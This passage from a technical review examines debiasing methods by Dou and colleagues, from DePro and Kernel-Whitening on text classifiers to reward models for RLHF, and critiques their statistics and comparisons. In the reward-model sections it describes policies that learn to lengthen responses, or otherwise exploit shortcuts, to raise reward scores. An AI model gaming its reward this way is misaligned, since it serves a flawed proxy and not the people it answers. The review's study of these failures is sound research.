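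If DePro and MoCaD vary as much as BERT did, the difference between two five-seed averages has a standard error of 1.5 × √(2/5), or about 0.95 points. A lead of 0.3 points could then easily be chance. The 9.2-point gain over BERT is nearly ten times the standard error, which is too large for the choice of seeds to explain. The 1.6 points that purification adds to decorrelation on HANS are less certain and might not appear if the experiment were repeated.

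The drop on MNLI is probably real too, because DePro's average of 83.2% is below the worst of the 100 BERT runs. Part of the drop may be because Dou and colleagues set aside a tenth of the training data for tuning.

### How the settings were chosen

Dou and colleagues tested six values for the number of cosines per feature and nine for the share of tokens to keep. The best combination was four cosines and 70% of the tokens for HANS, two cosines and 70% for Symmetric v1, and four cosines and 60% for Symmetric v2.

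The scores of 65.2% and 69.2% on the two Symmetric sets seem to come from differently tuned models, although both sets test models trained on FEVER and someone using DePro would have to choose one setting. It is also unclear which of the two models scored 84.5% on FEVER itself.

Dou and colleagues also don't make clear which data they used to choose the setting. They write that they ran these comparisons on "the development set", but finding the best setting for HANS or Symmetric requires scores on out-of-distribution examples, which the in-distribution development data can't provide. Symmetric v2 has a development split for this purpose, but they don't say what they used for HANS or the other version of Symmetric.

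Using HANS to choose a point in training can affect the score considerably. Zhou and colleagues picked the best point for ordinary BERT, with no debiasing, by its accuracy on 80% of HANS. Average accuracy on the remaining 20% was 64.3%, compared with 61.6% when they picked it using MNLI. A similar advantage would explain only part of DePro's gain over BERT, but it would be many times larger than DePro's lead over MoCaD. Tuning DePro this way would also weaken one of its claimed advantages, since tuning on examples that break the shortcut requires knowing the shortcut.

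### Kernel-Whitening

Later in 2022, the same group published another decorrelation method, Kernel-Whitening, with DePro co-author Songyang Gao as first author and Dou as second. Whitening transforms features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Kernel-Whitening gives the classifier new features, whereas DePro only weights the examples.

Gao and colleagues compute these by comparing each sentence representation x with a set S of reference representations. The similarity measure, a radial basis function kernel, is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The new features are

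φ(x) = G_x,S · G_S^(−1/2),

where G_x,S holds the similarities between x and the references, and G_S holds the similarities among the references. This is the Nyström approximation. For any two references, the inner product of their new features equals their kernel similarity, and for other sentences it is approximately equal. A linear operation on the new features can therefore remove some nonlinear dependence between the old ones.

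A batch of 32 examples is too small to represent the whole dataset, so the references also include a running average of representations from earlier batches. Kernel-Whitening then chooses example weights that reduce the covariance between the new features, much as DePro does. It trains BERT on the weighted loss and has no purification step.

With 384 new features, it averaged 70.9% on HANS, 66.2% on Symmetric v1 and 70.3% on Symmetric v2 over four seeds. Unlike DePro, it lost little or no in-distribution accuracy, scoring 83.9% on MNLI and 87.8% on FEVER. All five scores are higher than DePro's, though the 0.6-point difference on HANS could again be due to chance.

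Gao and colleagues also tried ordinary whitening, which removes only linear correlation. With 384 features, it reached 70.4% on HANS, about the same as DePro and half a point below the kernel version. The kernel version beat whitening by 0.3 points on Symmetric v1 and 2.0 on Symmetric v2. Nonlinear dependence seems to matter little on HANS, although both papers give it as the reason for their more complex mathematics.

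The method was less successful on a third task. The models were trained to spot duplicate questions on Quora, then tested on PAWS, where even pairs with different meanings share most of their words. Accuracy on the non-duplicates rose from BERT's 9.8% to 43.2%, but accuracy on the duplicates fell from 96.9% to 72.7%. Gao and colleagues claim the best results on seven of eight benchmarks. The claim holds only if scores from the version with 384 features are combined with scores from a version with 64, and plain BERT is left out of the comparison.

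Gao and colleagues' method took 38% longer than ordinary fine-tuning to train for one epoch on MNLI, and MoCaD took 164% longer. On FEVER, the figures were 34% and 127%. Their method thus added about a quarter as much time as MoCaD, a smaller saving than the factor of six they mention in their text. Dou and colleagues give no training times for DePro.

Gao and colleagues cite DePro only as related work, for its focus on task-relevant features, and don't mention that it also decorrelates them. Their results table omits DePro but includes MoCaD, with the 70.7% score on HANS that is missing from DePro's table. So the group that developed both DePro and Gao and colleagues' method never published a direct comparison of the two.

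### Text debiasing since 2022

The closest later comparisons by other teams do not fill that gap, because they leave out DePro. Lyu and colleagues tested on HANS and both Symmetric sets, and *DBR* (2025) compares its method with eight earlier ones on the same sets.

BERT-base methods have stayed around 70% on HANS since 2021. *CausalAPM* (2023) reports 71.1%, averaged over five seeds, and *DBR* reports 68.6% with no loss on MNLI. Differences of a point or less between these methods mean little. BERT dates from 2018, and these scores are now mainly of historical interest, as a record of what debiasing could do for a small model fine-tuned on one dataset.

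Newer work on spurious correlations in text often uses other tests, but some of its ideas resemble Dou's. Zhou and Zhu (2025), in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, combine a reweighted loss with feature selection based on how the prediction would change if a feature were different. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Using Latent Space Geometry*, describe the suspected shortcut in a natural-language prompt, locate it in the model's representation space and remove the matching part of each representation. They measure worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup of examples the model handles worst. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, their method raised it by more than 20% over ordinary training.

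## From text classifiers to reward models: what carried over

From 2023, Dou and several DePro co-authors worked on similar failures in reward models. These models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains chatbots to give responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to score the preferred response higher. A language model, called the policy, is then trained to write high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as.

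For a prompt x, a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, the usual reward-model loss is

L = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns the difference in scores into a probability. If the preferred response scores 2 and the other scores 1, the model gives the human choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. With scores of 4 and 1, the probability is 0.95 and the loss 0.05. The loss depends only on the gap, whether the gap comes from better content or from more words.

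A reward model is a classifier that predicts which of two responses a person chose, and it can learn shortcuts as BERT does. Response length can predict human preference much as word overlap predicts entailment. Length is harder to handle, though, because it isn't always misleading. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) points out that people usually prefer detailed responses, which take more words. Removing every link between length and reward would stop the model from rewarding some of the detail people value.

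RLHF also makes shortcuts more harmful. A classifier that relies on word overlap mislabels some test pairs, but the pairs stay the same. In RLHF, the policy trains on the reward model's scores, so if extra words raise the score, the policy learns to add them. The reward model must then score responses that look less and less like its training data.

### Length as a shortcut

*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) addressed length bias with product of experts, which combines a main model with a bias-only model during training and then discards the bias-only model. Dou was a co-author, and Rui Zheng, DePro's other lead author, shared first authorship. The main model had 7 billion parameters. The bias-only model had 560 million and a higher learning rate, because small models that learn fast tend to pick up simple patterns. The researchers also added random noise to the bias-only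 model's input to obscure the text's meaning while keeping its length.

For preference pairs, multiplying the two experts' probabilities and rescaling them is equivalent to adding their score gaps. The paper's formula instead takes logarithms of the raw scores, which can't work as written because some of the reported scores are negative.

The table shows the correlation between reward and length (Spearman's coefficient, which compares rankings) and how much longer the policies' responses became after RLHF. The policies started from three models, and the length figures are for prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness.

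| Model | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, product of experts | Lengthening, ordinary | Lengthening, product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.387 | 0.235 | 2% | 1% |
| LLaMA | 0.263 | 0.242 | 7% | 4% |
| Alpaca | 0.179 | 0.135 | 34% | 14% |

The correlation fell by 39% for BLOOMZ but only 8% for LLaMA. It is also a poor predictor of what happens in RLHF. Alpaca had the weakest correlation, yet its responses grew the most, and product of experts made the largest difference for it. Human judges preferred the resulting Alpaca policy to one trained with an ordinary reward model, giving it a score of 57.5% when ties counted as half a win.

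The bias-only expert probably learned to judge more than length. In tests by Shen and colleagues, this expert predicted human preferences almost as well as the main expert, with 56.4% against 57.1% at 560 million parameters and 66.7% against 67.5% at 7.1 billion. Judging which response is longer doesn't take a large model, so the ten-point rise in its accuracy suggests that the bias-only expert also learned something about quality. Product of experts then discourages the main expert from learning the same things about quality.

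Dou and Zheng raised that objection to product of experts in the DePro paper, arguing that such methods lose useful information from biased examples. Their other two objections apply less here, because Shen and colleagues train both experts at once, making the method end-to-end, and the weak expert needs no hand-built measure of length. Shen and colleagues cite Clark and colleagues, He and colleagues and *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, but not DePro, and they don't explain why they chose the family of methods that two of them had criticized a year earlier.

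### Responses that shift during training

Even a reward model without a length bias has to score responses from a policy that keeps changing. In *MetaRM*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) sampled two responses to each of 1,000 prompts at different stages of RLHF and found that the gaps between their scores varied less as training went on. They took this as a sign that the reward model was losing its ability to tell responses apart. The scores alone could also mean that the responses had become more alike in quality.

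Their remedy, MetaRM, needs no new human comparisons. It samples k responses s₁, …, sₖ from the current policy and measures how far apart their scores are:

J(θ) = (2/k²) Σ σ(|r(x, sᵢ) − r(x, sⱼ)|),

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses and θ stands for the reward model's parameters. Each training step has two parts. MetaRM first moves the parameters temporarily in the direction that widens the gaps, then computes the gradient of the ordinary preference loss at that temporary point and applies it to the original parameters:

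θ′ = θ + η∇J(θ), then θ_new = θ − α∇L(θ′).

The step sizes η and α are fixed in advance. J contains no information about which response is better. It rises whenever the scores spread out, even if the reward model is separating responses by length, so the model can learn the right order only from the old preference pairs.

Dou and colleagues argue that the update gives more weight to preference pairs that help separate the new responses, and less to the others. This would make MetaRM similar to DePro, which also weights its training examples. But in the simplest case, where the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the update does the opposite. A pair's influence is then proportional to 1 − σ(m), where m is the gap in favour of the preferred response. If m is 1, this factor is 0.27. It falls to 0.18 if the temporary step widens the gap to 1.5, and rises to 0.38 if the step narrows the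 gap to 0.5. After the temporary step spreads out the scores of the new responses, MetaRM therefore learns most from the pairs whose gaps that step narrowed or reversed. A large neural network's features also change during training, so its behaviour could differ.

The experiments used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and repeated RLHF for several rounds, retraining the reward model each time on the original preference data. GPT-4 and human judges compared responses to 100 prompts per test. In GPT-4's comparisons, the best round beat ordinary RLHF by 54% to 15% on harmlessness, 65% to 5% on helpfulness and 62% to 31% on summaries, with the rest ties. Human judges gave similar results of 58% to 18%, 67% to 5% and 54% to 27%, respectively.

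These margins are large, but they come from the third or fourth round of MetaRM, while the training curves show only one run of ordinary RLHF. Part of the gain could come from the extra rounds, so a fairer test would also repeat ordinary RLHF three or four times. On helpfulness, MetaRM's win rate against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 39% in round one to 73% in round three, then dropped to 67% in round four.

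### Scoring a response without reading the prompt

In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reward models can neglect the prompt, much as MNLI classifiers can neglect the premise. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF and removed increasing amounts of the context (the user's question and any earlier conversation), starting from the beginning. The model picked the preferred response 72.0% of the time with the full context, 71.9% without the first half, and 68.5% without the first 90%.

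The last tenth of a conversation usually includes the latest question, so this test keeps some of the most useful text. Dou and colleagues found that the relevant passages cluster near the end. When they removed 97% of the context, accuracy fell to 61.8%, which shows that the model did use the ending.

Changing the context gives stronger evidence. In one example, a user asked for tips on switching to a plant-based diet, and a response about meal planning scored 3.06. When the researchers rewrote the conversation so that the user asked how to reduce their environmental impact, the same response still scored 2.91. On a dataset in which a change of scenario reverses the preferred response, the reward model failed to change its choice in 81% of cases.

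AttnRM, their remedy, acts on attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs other parts of the text when it processes a token. The reward comes from the final token, so AttnRM raises that token's attention to the context. It maximises

log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) + βZ − γD,

where Z is the average attention to the context, D is the unevenness of that attention across tokens, and both are averaged over the two responses. Without D, the model could raise Z by fixing on a few tokens. For long conversations, AttnRM divides the context into ten segments, asks another language model such as GPT-4o which ones matter for judging the responses, and raises attention only to those.

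AttnRM resembles DePro's purification, which also selects relevant text and strengthens its influence. But DePro ranks tokens by the classifier's own gradients, which can favour shortcut words, while AttnRM selects text using an outside model that wasn't trained on the reward model's preference pairs. Still, more attention to a passage doesn't guarantee that the reward depends on it in the right way.

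On four sets of preference data unlike HH-RLHF, AttnRM raised average accuracy from 58.8% to 60.7%, compared with 60.1% for a method that averages several reward models. The results were clearer after RLHF. With GPT-4o as the judge, policies trained with AttnRM beat those trained with an ordinary reward model by 36% to 20% on harmlessness, 38% to 22% on helpfulness and 62% to 29% on summaries. It makes sense that summaries benefited most, because judging a summary requires reading the original. In the plant-based example, the AttnRM score fell from 2.89 to 1.57 when the question changed.

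### Comparing policies

AttnRM still learns from ordinary human comparisons. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* that such comparisons are expensive and inconsistent, and that reward models trained on them generalize poorly. Their method, POLAR, first trains a reward model to recognize whether two responses came from the same policy, a step that requires no human labels.

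Each pre-training example has a prompt, two responses A₁ and A₂ from one language model, and a response B from another. The reward model takes a reference response and a candidate, and the loss is

−log σ(r(x, A₁, A₂) − r(x, A₁, B)).

In pretraining, POLAR learns to score a response from the same policy as the reference above one from a different policy. In a second stage, people rank three responses to a prompt, and the model learns to score the second-best above the worst, using the best as the reference. During RLHF, POLAR scores each new response against a reference that shows the desired kind of response.

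Unlike the earlier methods, POLAR addresses shortcuts by relying on broad pre-training to produce better features, without a bias-only model or a term for a particular cue. But policies also differ in length, formatting and the phrases they use most, and the pre-training loss rewards the model for using any of these to tell them apart. The model then has to learn which differences matter from the human rankings in the second stage.

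The version with 7 billion parameters raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B on 20 benchmarks from 47.4% to 56.3%. The best of the conventional reward models, with 72 billion parameters, raised it to 49.6%. POLAR has the advantage of a reference response, so Dou and colleagues tested how much each part contributes, using another policy, InternLM3-8B:

| Training | Average over 20 benchmarks |
|---|---|
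| No RLHF | 56.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the reference responses alone | 56.4% |
| Reward model without pre-training or references | 59.7% |
| Reward model with references but no pre-training | 60.8% |
| Full POLAR | 63.2% |

Pre-training adds 2.4 points and references add 1.0. Imitating the references directly adds nothing, so the reward model does more than pass on good answers.

POLAR also predicted human preferences much more accurately, scoring 81.0% on science and technology questions compared with 54.8% for the best conventional model. Pre-training seems to explain less of that gap, since models without it were competitive on the preference tests and fell behind only in RLHF. A high score on those tests therefore doesn't guarantee a good training signal.

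### Three uses of mutual information

In 2026, the group returned to reward models that neglect the context. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DARM*, with Dou as third author, trace the problem to training pairs in which the quality of a response depends only weakly on the context. If one response is fluent and the other garbled, for example, a model can choose correctly without knowing the question. DARM adds a term to the reward-model objective that raises the conditional mutual information between the context X and the reward R, given the response Y:

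I(X; R | Y) = H(R | Y) − H(R | X, Y),

where H measures uncertainty. If the same response always gets the same score, whatever the question, this quantity is zero. Suppose instead that a response appears equally often after two questions and gets a high score after one and a low score after the other. Knowing the question then removes all uncertainty about which score it gets, and the quantity is one bit.

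It would still be one bit if the high score went to the wrong question. Like the score gaps in MetaRM, the term makes the reward model more sensitive but doesn't indicate which answer is right. The model has to learn that from human comparisons. Liu and colleagues report that DARM scores responses more accurately than strong baselines, on data similar to its training data and on unfamiliar data, and leads to better-aligned policies.

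Mutual information had appeared in Dou's work twice in 2022. Besides DePro, there was MINER, a method by Xiao Wang, Dou and colleagues for recognizing names that never occurred in the training data. The three methods apply it to different things:

| Method | Mutual information between | Change |
|---|---|---|
| MINER | a name's representation and details specific to that name | lowered |
| MINER | a name's representation and its context or general form | raised |
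| DePro | each selected token and the sentence representation | raised |
| DARM | the context and the reward, once the response is known | raised |

DARM's term is a more direct remedy than DePro's because it targets what the output depends on. DePro's term targets what the representation contains, which a classifier can ignore. Applied to MNLI, DARM's term would raise the mutual information between the premise and the predicted label, given the hypothesis. That would discourage a model from guessing from the hypothesis alone. It would not discourage reliance on word overlap, because overlap depends on the premise too.

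VRPO, listed under 2026 on Shihan Dou's ACL Anthology page, may be a closer match to purification. It trains the value model, which predicts future reward during reinforcement learning, to filter out noise and capture key words, partly by using an information bottleneck to limit how much of the input reaches the representation. InfoBERT has a similar term, which DePro left out.

Other groups have used similar methods. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* raises the mutual information between rewards and human preferences and lowers it between rewards and biased attributes such as length. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (2025) splits the reward into a part that depends only on the response and a part that also depends on the prompt. DARM addressed a similar problem a year earlier. Like DePro, *One Bias After Another*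 (2026) works on internal features, but it removes specific spurious ones from a finished reward model without retraining it.

### The problem, the people and the technique

The problem of spurious correlations carried over most clearly. Shen and colleagues describe a "spurious correlation" between reward and length, and Dou and colleagues write in *Lost in the Context* that the reward model "has learned a shortcut". DePro was meant to fix the same kind of failure in BERT. MetaRM and POLAR address a broader problem, since responses can shift during training without any particular shortcut.

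The earlier work and the reward-model research also share researchers. Dou is an author of all five reward-model papers and shares first authorship of MetaRM, AttnRM and POLAR. Zheng worked on the length-bias paper and MetaRM but not on the later three. Songyang Gao, who worked on DePro and led Kernel-Whitening, is an author of MetaRM and POLAR. But Dou also published on code generation, instruction tuning, medical benchmarks and many other topics in these years, so picking out five papers can make the research look more like a single line of work than it was.

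The technique mostly did not carry over. Decorrelation produced most of DePro's gains, but the length-bias paper, MetaRM, AttnRM and POLAR do not use it, and DARM adds a mutual-information term instead. AttnRM, DARM and VRPO loosely resemble purification in that they also aim to make a model depend more on relevant text. The length-bias paper, MetaRM and AttnRM do not cite DePro. Any link between DePro and these reward models is therefore an interpretation based on shared authors and similar ideas. Other groups also use mutual information, so such ideas could have come from elsewhere.
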